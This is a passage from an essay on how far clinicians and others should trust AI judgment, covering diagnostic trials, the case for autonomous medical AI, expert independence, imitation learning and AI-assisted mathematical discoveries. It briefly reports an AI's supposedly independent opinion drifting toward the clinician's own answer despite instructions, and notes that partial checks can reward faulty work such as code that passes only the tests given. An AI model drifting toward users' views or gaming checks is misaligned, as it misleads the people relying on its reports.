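In the trial by Everett and colleagues, deferring to the AI seemed to do little harm. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about three points higher overall than those who saw it second, though that difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment. The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the trial's abstract is a median), and the researchers had planted no errors in its advice, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. If more of the advice had been wrong, clinicians who saw it second could easily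 have done better.

After the clinicians who answered first saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In most cases their scores improved or stayed the same, but the advice made some decisions worse.

Answering first caused a different problem, because the clinicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent opinion shifted towards them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. This sometimes happened despite instructions to disregard the clinician's answer. A doctor might take the resulting agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own answer. A simple fix is to have the software generate the AI's opinion before giving it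 the doctor's.

### Giving people only some of the cases

An institution can also let people decide some cases and leave the rest to the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, reports a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy gave people only the cases where the AI was uncertain, because participants often made its most confident answers less accurate. Participants gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but trusted their own impressions too much.

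This policy beat leaving everything to the AI, so people were still useful. But showing them the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Most of the benefit came from assigning each case to either a person or the AI, rather than having them work on it together. The newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was only a correlation.

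This division works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. The researchers could ensure that because they had the correct answers for a large set of statements. Their online fact-checking task also differed from medicine because the participants were laypeople and a wrong verdict hurt no one.

### The argument for removing the doctor

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, challenges the idea that doctors should always have the final say. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians with or without AI, at least for cognitive tasks. Their co-authors are the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai.

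They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while reliance on it may erode doctors' skills. They argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, people who step in to correct it will make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

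Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out much of their evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians favourably rated how Google's AMIE system drew out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a randomized trial, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. The essay's evidence for the claim about combinations is the 2024 meta-analysis and a later review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

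Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai, according to Medical Economics. These investments are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument wrong.

The argument depends on the claim about combinations. The arithmetic at the start of this section supports the direction of that claim, because a better AI leaves people fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to change by mistake. But an average over laboratory experiments doesn't show that every combination must do worse. In Everett's trial, clinicians who saw the AI first came within two points of the AI's average. Participants in most of the pooled experiments also had no feedback, and people who use a system for years might learn when to overrule it.

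The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess computer has complete information about the board, whereas a doctor may have noticed something about the patient that nobody entered in the record.

### What the critics say

Physicians' groups reject the conclusion. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Four replies are stronger than insisting on that principle.

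*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians use written vignettes, which cannot establish that a system is safe or effective in real care. Sumant Ranji of the University of California, San Francisco, makes a related point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. In a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI aid improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, so better scores on the steps of care don't necessarily mean healthier patients. However, the trial isn't evidence for keeping the doctor in charge, because it tested doctors with AI and not AI alone.

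*Missing context.* A vignette contains facts that someone has already collected. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out taking a history, examining the patient and choosing tests. In a clinic, a doctor may notice that a patient is frightened, smells of alcohol or can't afford the drug. Under the overlap model, a person adds most here because the AI lacks this information. But that is mainly a reason to have a person examine the patient and tell the AI what they find. It justifies giving the person a veto only when they can't put the information into words or the AI can't use it properly. AMIE's results also suggest that AI may become good at asking for much of what is missing.

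According to epocrates, regulation and liability assume that a human supervises care, and insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician. Patients need someone to be accountable for mistakes, but the law could hold a hospital or developer responsible without requiring a person to approve every decision. A doctor who signs off on output they can't usefully check takes the blame without making the patient safer.

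An AI can be more accurate than a doctor on average and still occasionally make mistakes that no doctor would make. Suppose that among 10,000 patients an AI makes 10 disastrous errors, and a supervising doctor catches 5 of them but also wrongly overrides 200 correct decisions, each with minor consequences. The doctor's supervision does more good than harm if a disaster is more than 40 times as bad as a minor error, which is easy to believe if the disaster is a death. This is the best argument for human oversight of a very accurate AI. However, it assumes that doctors will notice a disastrous error after thousands of good answers, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that.

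The essay concedes some of this, acknowledging that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing, and that physicians still match or beat AI in a few studies, including on cases with atypical features.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Researchers would need to randomize real patients to a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or an AI that decides alone within a narrow task and passes certain cases to a doctor. The AI would have to gather its own information instead of receiving a prepared summary. Ranji calls for comparisons that measure clinical outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended consequences. If patients assigned to the AI did at least as well on all these measures as patients whose doctors had long practice with the same AI, Emanuel and colleagues would be right about that task.

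Rare failures would be hard to rule out with such trials. If a disaster never occurs in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that an AI causes fewer than one disaster in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 disaster-free cases. Law and payment rules also make it hard to test AI alone on patients.

Hospitals can collect part of the evidence without letting an AI act alone. They could record the final decisions as well as the first answers they need to estimate the AI's reliability. Once more is known about the patients, independent experts could review a random sample of the disagreements. They would count how often doctors corrected the AI and how often they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, weighting each case by the harm at stake. If the weighted corrections exceed the weighted mistakes,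 the doctor's veto is helping patients. Otherwise, the hospital should limit the veto to the kinds of case where it helps.

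## Does judgment learned by imitation deserve less trust?

A second opinion helps only if the second adviser can be right where the first is wrong. Language models learned most of their medicine from what people wrote about it, so they may have learned people's mistakes too. If so, agreement between a model and a person is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers. But learning by imitation doesn't by itself make a model less accurate than a person, so it isn't enough reason to trust the model's judgment less.

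A perfect copy of an excellent doctor would answer any question as she would. Her patients should therefore trust the copy exactly as much as they trust her when she is on holiday and they have to ask it instead. But asking it for a second opinion after she has given hers would be a waste of time, because it would give the same answer.

### When agreement adds nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson should side with whichever of two disagreeing experts has more supporters. He thought counting supporters could mislead, as when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand followers agreeing with him would add no evidence that he is right.

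Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert, X, says that a claim is true. A listener should multiply the odds of the claim by the chance that X would say this if the claim were true, divided by the chance that X would say it if the claim were false. If a second person, Y, then agrees with X, the listener should multiply the odds again, by:

P(Y agrees | X said it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X said it and it is false)

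This ratio determines how much Y's agreement should change the odds that X is right. A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with X only 70% of the time, but does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

The table shows what different people's agreement is worth if the claim starts at even odds and X is right 80% of the time.

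| Second person | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Ratio | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Half-hearted follower | 70% | 70% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent colleague | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Independent colleague as good as X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Partial independence therefore has some value. Goldman describes two ways to get it. Y can reach a conclusion without relying on X, as when two witnesses see the same event or two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y can start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail.

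A language model that learned a claim from textbooks still depends on the people who wrote them. Its agreement with a textbook adds evidence for the claim only if the model would have been less likely to agree had the textbook been wrong. This could happen, for example, if the training text also contained experimental results that contradicted the claim and the model's output reflected them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often picked up their views from the same third person. His reply applies at least as strongly to language models, since different companies train their models on much of the same text.

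### Thinking separately and thinking differently

Running one model ten times, with each answer hidden from the other runs, does little to produce independent opinions. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) explains why by distinguishing experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives. Ten identical experts could each decide without consulting the others, but asking all of them would be like checking the same evidence ten times. The ten runs may cancel out some random errors, but they won't reveal a gap in what the model learned.

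Different perspectives aren't enough either if nobody uses them. Wright compares a panel of three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with a panel of a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist. The mixed panel is less likely to accept a false claim about unemployment, because its members can raise a wider range of objections. But this advantage disappears if the other two defer to the macroeconomist.

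Wright also warns against assuming that dependence always makes a group less reliable. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén had offered a proof that, other things being equal, a claim is more likely to be true when the experts who agree on it are more autonomous. Wright found that the proof assumes autonomous experts and experts who depend on each other are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so the assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If instead the two groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, agreement among the dependent experts is the stronger evidence that it is true.

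How people influence each other therefore determines whether dependence helps or harms. Suppose an AI points out a blood result that a doctor had overlooked, and she checks it and changes her diagnosis. She is now less independent of the AI and probably more accurate. If she had instead changed her diagnosis because the AI is usually right, she would also be less independent, but she would have added no scrutiny of her own.

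### What shared errors do to agreement and dispute

In the earlier worked example, an AI was right 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, so both were wrong in 2 of 100 cases. Now suppose that they learned from the same sources and are both wrong in 8 of 100 cases, while each is as accurate as before.

| Out of 100 yes-or-no cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
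|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 97% | 91% |
| Chance the AI is right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |

When the person and the AI share errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. The AI alone is right 90% of the time, and the person's agreement raises this by less than one percentage point. The person agrees with the AI in 87% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong, so their agreement barely helps to distinguish the two, even if neither has heard the other's opinion.

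Yet the case for following the AI in a dispute gets stronger. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so their disagreements contain only the mistakes that one of them makes alone. The AI makes 10 mistakes and the person makes 20. They share 8, so the AI makes 2 alone and the person makes 12. Removing the same number of mistakes from both totals raises the person's share of those that remain, so the odds in favour of the AI rise from 18:8 to 12:2.

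This can change what someone should do. In the earlier example, if wrongly following the AI was three times as bad as wrongly overruling it, the person should have followed it only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, so they were right to overrule it. With shared errors and the same threshold, the person should follow it.

So doctors who find out that an AI learned medicine from their own profession's writing should be less reassured when it agrees with them, but they shouldn't conclude that they can safely overrule it. This argument assumes that the AI is more accurate overall. If the person were more accurate, shared errors would favour the person instead. The argument also doesn't apply to cases like Meehl's broken leg, where the person knows something decisive that the AI doesn't.

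Shared errors also limit what a doctor and an AI can achieve together, however they divide the work. If someone settled every disagreement between them correctly, the final answer would be right in 98 of 100 cases with independent errors, but in only 92 with shared ones. A hospital that investigated only disagreements would miss the other 8, because the doctor and the AI agree on the wrong answer. To find these errors, it would need to check some of the cases where they agree against independent evidence, such as a laboratory test.

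### How an imitator can beat its sources

None of this prevents a model trained to predict what people do from becoming more accurate than the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could happen in chess. They trained models to predict the next character in records of online games, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

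The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The gap is large for the first model, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent would normally win more than 90% of the available game points.

The improvement came from how the researchers selected moves. If a program picks moves in proportion to the model's probabilities, it plays like a random member of the training group. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this can't beat the best member. But if the program nearly always picks the most probable move, known as sampling at low temperature, the result is in effect a vote among the players. Weak players often play sensible moves and then blunder at a critical moment, but different players make different blunders, so the vote removes many of them. Consistent with this, most of the improvement came from large gains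 in a small number of positions.

This effect can be strong. Suppose each source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. With three sources, the majority answer is right about 65% of the time, the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 11 sources, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

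Now suppose that all the sources have learned the same wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, and that each is right two-thirds of the time on the rest. Each source is still right 60% of the time overall. But the vote can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many sources take part, because they all give the same wrong answer to that tenth.

Voting removes individual blunders, but it can make a common mistake more likely. If each source has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 sources is right only about 2% of the time. A program that picked answers in proportion to how often people gave them would be right 40% of the time.

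The third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suspect this was why. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but a player rated 2000 knows things that a player rated 1500 doesn't, and no vote among weaker players will supply that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

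### Choosing and combining sources

Voting is one of three routes described in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested each route on a fictional world of people, places and relationships, so that the models could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with limited or faulty knowledge, wrote short texts about this world, and the researchers trained language models on these texts.

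*Denoising* works like a vote among the experts a model learns from. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer could win with only about 20% of the votes because the wrong votes were scattered over many different answers.

*Selection* can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know a subject write about it more. Suppose nine people believe a myth about a drug and one pharmacist knows better. If each writes one post, nine of the ten posts are wrong. If the pharmacist writes 20 posts while the others write one each, 20 of the 29 posts are correct. In the experiment, models got nearly every answer right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. Selection can't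 be relied on for subjects that attract a lot of writing by people who know little about them.

*Generalization* produces answers that no single source knew. One expert might know which country a woman was born in, and another might know that country's capital. A model trained on both could name the capital of the country where she was born. Models found this much harder, answering 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this turns the problem back into one of selection, because each half of the answer is something an expert knew.

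The experts in the generalization test wrote nothing false, so the test doesn't show whether a model could combine true facts to correct an error that all its sources shared. Abreu and colleagues also leave out skill discovery, their term for a model acquiring an ability that none of its sources had.

### Learning from answers that can be checked

Training on checkable tasks can correct a shared error, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not how many people gave it. Suppose nine out of ten writers make the same mistake in a type of calculation. A model trained only to predict their text will tend to make it too. If the model then practises on such calculations and a program checks its answers, the common wrong answer gets no reward.

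Imitation still matters, because the model has to produce a right answer before the procedure can reinforce it. Training on text written by people makes right answers likely enough for this to happen. For example, a model that gets a problem right in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Some systems have learned without human examples. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won, and Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed the previous champion programs. Chess is unusually suited to this because a computer can play millions of games and get an exact result from each.

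In Goldman's terms, practice of this kind gives the model a way to reach the truth that is partly independent of the people it learned from. Its agreement with them is then stronger evidence that they are right, because it would have been less likely to agree if they had been wrong. Training on people's ratings has less of this effect, because raters who share a misconception will reward answers that repeat it.

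A check can reward faulty work if it measures only part of what matters. A program that checks only the final number will reward a model even if it reached that number by faulty reasoning, and one that runs a few tests on software will reward code that passes those tests but fails in other cases.

### Two answers that nobody had written down

Two mathematical results from 2026 show that a model doesn't always succeed by copying a human answer. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1.

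OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, *n* points can be arranged so that at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the argument and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. A vote among the model's sources would therefore probably have given the wrong answer.

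The model's success relied heavily on human work. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier papers in algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The old grid construction uses one such system, while the new proof uses an endless sequence of increasingly complicated ones, which number theorists already knew how to build. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing tools, apparently for the first time on this problem. This looks like the generalization route, in which a model combines what different groups of experts knew separately.

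The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture. Take a map that uses polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone everywhere.

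In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that breaks this rule. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map, and the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The paper also verifies the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

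Terence Tao explained the map on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be recovered from that output. A student could confirm this in a few minutes, but finding the map was much harder. Three general polynomials of the same degree have 360 coefficients to adjust between them, while 1,329 terms must all cancel to keep the determinant constant. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The two-variable version of the conjecture remains open.

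Claude's output could still repeat an outdated record. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, describes its author asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and the problem was still open, which had matched the literature until a few days earlier. Because the answer repeated the literature, it was not independent confirmation of a textbook that made the same claim.

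### How far mathematics extends

People could accept either result without deferring to an AI. Mathematicians could check the unit distance proof line by line, and software could check much of it too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean that assumes only two earlier published theorems. These checks justify trust in the results, but they don't show how often the models' unchecked answers are right.

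OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Suppose a model produces 100 proposed proofs and 99 are wrong. A mathematician who can reliably check them loses some time but gains a theorem. A doctor who acted on 100 unchecked recommendations of the same quality would do enormous harm. A model can therefore be very valuable for discovery even when its unverified judgment deserves little trust.

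OpenAI argues that a model's ability to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant subjects should also be useful in fields such as biology and medicine. This seems plausible, and the results weaken the general claim that a model can only repeat what people have already concluded. But how well these abilities carry over probably depends on how much of the new field can be checked. Medicine has some good checks, such as a biopsy that later confirms or rules out a cancer. It is harder to check whether a frail patient would be better off without an operation, because doctors see only the outcome of the choice they made.

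### Do models only simulate judgment?

Some critics think accuracy is irrelevant because models don't make judgments at all. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues this in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He compares a language model to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. In his view, the model has patterns of words but no access to the things the words refer to, so it can't form beliefs, revise them or represent truth. He and his colleagues use *epistemia* to mean the mistake of taking plausible language as a sign of knowledge.

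In one experiment, 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but Quattrociocchi reports that the models' explanations reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts, past events and experience.

This supports his warning about fluency more than his claim about truth. Stated reasons are weak evidence of how either a model or a person reached a rating, and even if the two processes differ completely, that doesn't show which is more often right. The mathematical results also give reason to doubt the argument. Either completing patterns in text can sometimes lead to the truth, including a correct proof that most experts would have bet against, or "completing patterns" doesn't fully describe what these models do. Some models can also run programs or look things up,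 so they can test an answer, to a limited extent, against something other than their training text.

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that new scientific knowledge starts in conversations within small groups of experts and is written down only later, so a model trained on text gets the settled results but misses the conversations that led to them. They think that when models seem to get cleverer, it is often because people have written down more solutions.

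One of their examples is a paper that challenged the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one physicist called it professionally done. But the physicists Collins asked ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because of the paper's style. Collins and Thorne doubt that a model could make such a decision well from text alone.

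They also tested models in April 2025 with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. The contestant picks a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat and offers a chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that the contestant might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers used did consider it, although two got the odds wrong.

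The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers left out four human answers, two that gave no explanation and two that fixated on the original problem. The question also doesn't say which prize the contestant wants, so assuming the usual one isn't absurd. Still, the contrast is striking, and it fits other cases that Collins and Thorne describe. When GPT-4o was asked about a cat that was already dead when it went into a box with a radioactive isotope, it gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive, as in the famous thought experiment. A model can evidently repeat a well-known answer and overlook the details of a new question.

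Collins and Thorne expected models to solve their puzzle once people had discussed it online, and said in advance that such a success would not show better reasoning. So only new problems can test their theory. They predict that models will fail on new kinds of questions that people haven't written about. The unit distance problem was old, but its solution was new, and what people had written about it was mostly misleading. A model's success on it is hard to explain if the intelligence is all in the written solutions.

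They accept that machines could contribute to research in fields with fixed rules and little disagreement about methods. Mathematics has very clear rules for what counts as a proof, so this concession covers part of the case. But no rule specified that the model should look in a distant part of number theory for an answer to a question about points in a plane.

### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a way of forming beliefs is trustworthy if it usually leads to true ones. On this view, an AI model's origins matter only as far as they affect how often it is right, and about what. Goldman similarly defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions correctly. If models have no beliefs, they aren't experts in his sense, and philosophers disagree about whether authority requires beliefs.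 But people can rely on a tool without thinking it has beliefs, as a patient relies on a thermometer.

Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. Few people can check an astronomer's eclipse prediction far in advance, but anyone outside on the day can see whether the eclipse happens. We can judge a model the same way. If Quattrociocchi's well-read doctor has the better record, should a patient still prefer one who has examined thousands of bodies but is more often wrong? Many people would hesitate, perhaps because they suspect the well-read doctor will fail badly at something the tests didn't cover.

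People also learn much of what they know by imitation. Medical students memorise textbooks and copy senior doctors long before they can evaluate what they are learning. Collins and Thorne describe an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, but the scientists could get it right without knowing why it mattered.

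The example supports both sides. The diagrams left out the detail that mattered, so someone who learned only from documents would have failed, as Collins and Thorne fear models will. But the scientists who built working lasers did so by imitating a practice they didn't understand. If we rejected judgment just because it was learned by imitation, we would have to reject most professional judgment too.

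People usually learn from the results of their actions as well as by imitation. A doctor who prescribes the textbook dose can notice that a patient gets dizzy. This is a real advantage, though late or missing feedback often limits it.

The reliabilist reply has a gap because a track record describes only the kinds of cases it contains. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on familiar cases and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If 95% of the test cases are familiar, it will score 88%, and a doctor with an unusual patient couldn't tell from that score that the model is much less accurate on such cases. How the model learned suggests that it is more likely to fail where people wrote little, where most of them were wrong, where the facts have recently changed, or where a new question closely resembles a famous old one. A hospital could collect more cases of these kinds and measure the model's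 accuracy on them separately.

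## Should AI advice replace a person's own reasoning or be added to it?

A doctor who expects an AI to be right more often than she is could adopt its diagnosis and set her own reasoning aside, or she could treat the diagnosis as one more piece of evidence. Philosophers have long argued over the same choice when the advice comes from a human expert. They call a source an *epistemic authority* for someone if it is much better placed than that person to reach the truth in some domain.

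In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons for or against a claim rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Zagzebski adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator agree to follow the ruling instead of weighing it against their own views. Arnon Keren accepts preemption but argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that Raz's justification for it applies to commands and not to beliefs. One reason to agree is that a mistaken ruling can still be useful because it ends the quarrel, while a mistaken diagnosis has no similar benefit.

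In the survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022), not to be confused with Zagzebski's book of the same title, Jäger sides with critics such as Katherine Dormandy, who think people should usually weigh an authority's view together with their own reasons. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Jennifer Lackey rejects both always adding an authority's view to one's own reasons and always replacing those reasons with it.

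### The track-record argument

The main argument for replacing your own reasoning with AI advice is that it reduces errors. If an adviser is right more often than you are about some kind of question, it is also more likely to be right when the two of you disagree, so you lower your expected accuracy each time you side with yourself. Your error rate falls part of the way to the adviser's if you sometimes defer, and all the way if you always do. On this argument, your own reasoning should not affect the decision.

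In the earlier worked example, the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Following the AI in all 26 disagreements gives 90 right answers in 100, and following it in a random half of them gives about 85. Assume also that the two possible answers are equally common and the two errors equally bad. If all you have is two yes-or-no verdicts and the reliability of each source, the weaker verdict never changes which answer you should choose, so you can't do better than always following the more reliable source.

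But the person's weaker verdict should still affect how sure they are of the AI's answer. The AI is right 97% of the time when the person agrees with it and 69% of the time when they don't. Someone who ignored their own verdict would be 90% sure in every case. They wouldn't know that the 26 cases where they disagreed with the AI most needed checking, and they might act on its answer when the risk of error was too high. Zagzebski writes about whether to believe a claim, not how confident to be in it. Jäger also considers a version of preemption on which a person should adopt the authority's degree of confidence as well, but that version fails even in this simple example.

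### When a person's own reasons help

The track-record argument relies on averages, and a person may know that the case in front of them isn't average. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and the person can recognise one kind that they get right 95% of the time. If that kind makes up 20 of every 100 cases, the person should overrule the AI on those 20, getting 19 right instead of 18. If they follow it on the other 80, they will be right in 91 cases overall.

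This gain is easy to lose. A person who averages 80% and gets 19 of those 20 right is right on only about 76% of the rest. If they mistake another 20 cases for the kind they are good at and overrule the AI there too, their total falls to about 88, lower than if they had always followed the AI. A person's own reasons therefore help only if they carry information about the particular case and the person gives that information the right weight.

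Zagzebski could accept this. She thinks you should treat a source as an authority only if you conscientiously judge that believing it is more likely to get you to the truth than working the answer out yourself, and the AI fails that condition on the 20 special cases. Constantin and Grundmann, who also defend preemption, argue similarly about an example that Jäger discusses. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say the layperson may trust their eyes, because the question no longer belongs to the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then lose authority even if the layperson did see the comet, which is odd. The disagreement is partly about what to call an authority, since both sides agree that the layperson should look.

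A person can have good reasons and still be right to set them aside. As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Józef Bocheński carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed. Jäger uses the story to suggest that a layperson may have good reasons that an authority doesn't know about. But Bocheński should have overruled his instructor only if his calculations made him more likely than the instructor to be right about that route.

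A reason can also lose value because the authority has already used it. Dormandy argues that an authority's belief plus an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. Defenders of preemption object that this counts the reason twice if the authority relied on it too. Jäger answers that "the authority believes this partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself, so a person can still use both. The two reasons are different, but *r* adds support only if it still changes the odds once the person knows the authority's view. The dipstick result that the Danish physicians counted twice was a reason to suspect infection, but it added little once they knew the AI's result.

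### Why confidence is not enough

If people try to avoid these problems by following whichever source is more confident, they can do worse than if they always followed the least accurate source. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can happen with any fixed rule for turning the sources' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source. The proof assumes that each source's probabilities are calibrated, which means that, for example, 80% of the answers a source gives with 80% confidence are right.

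The following example shows how this can happen. In 100 cases, an AI is always 80% confident.

| | Cases | Doctor's confidence | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees | 70 | 97% | 68 | 68 |
| Doctor disagrees | 30 | 60% | 12 | 18 |

Of 100 cases, the AI is right in 80 and the doctor in 86, and both are calibrated. Whenever they disagree, the AI is more confident but usually wrong. In another 100 cases their roles are reversed, so each is right in 166 of the 200, or 83%. Someone who follows whichever is more confident is right in only 160, or 80%, and averaging their probabilities gives the same result. A person with records of past disagreements would learn to follow whichever is less confident and be right in 172, or 86%.

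This theorem gives some support to replacing a person's reasoning with AI advice. Unless the two sources are independent or there is data on how their answers relate, always following the same source is the only policy guaranteed not to do worse than both. But the theorem is about the worst case, and a policy that fails in some situations may do well in most.

The theorem's one exception is a source that is completely certain, because a calibrated source is never wrong when it is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that either the person or the AI could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The clinician who stopped staff from giving extra fluid to a dialysis patient did roughly this. But people who feel certain are often wrong, so the exception covers fewer cases than they may think.

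### Lange's objections to replacement

Lange applies this debate to AI. Replacement may seem more attractive for some AI systems than for human experts, because these systems don't get tired and can improve faster. But Lange thinks three standard objections to replacement are also stronger for AI.

Authorities don't know everything. A patient can ask whether a doctor considered an allergy, but many AI systems don't show what information they used. Lange worries that users will assume a very accurate system already accounts for whatever they know.

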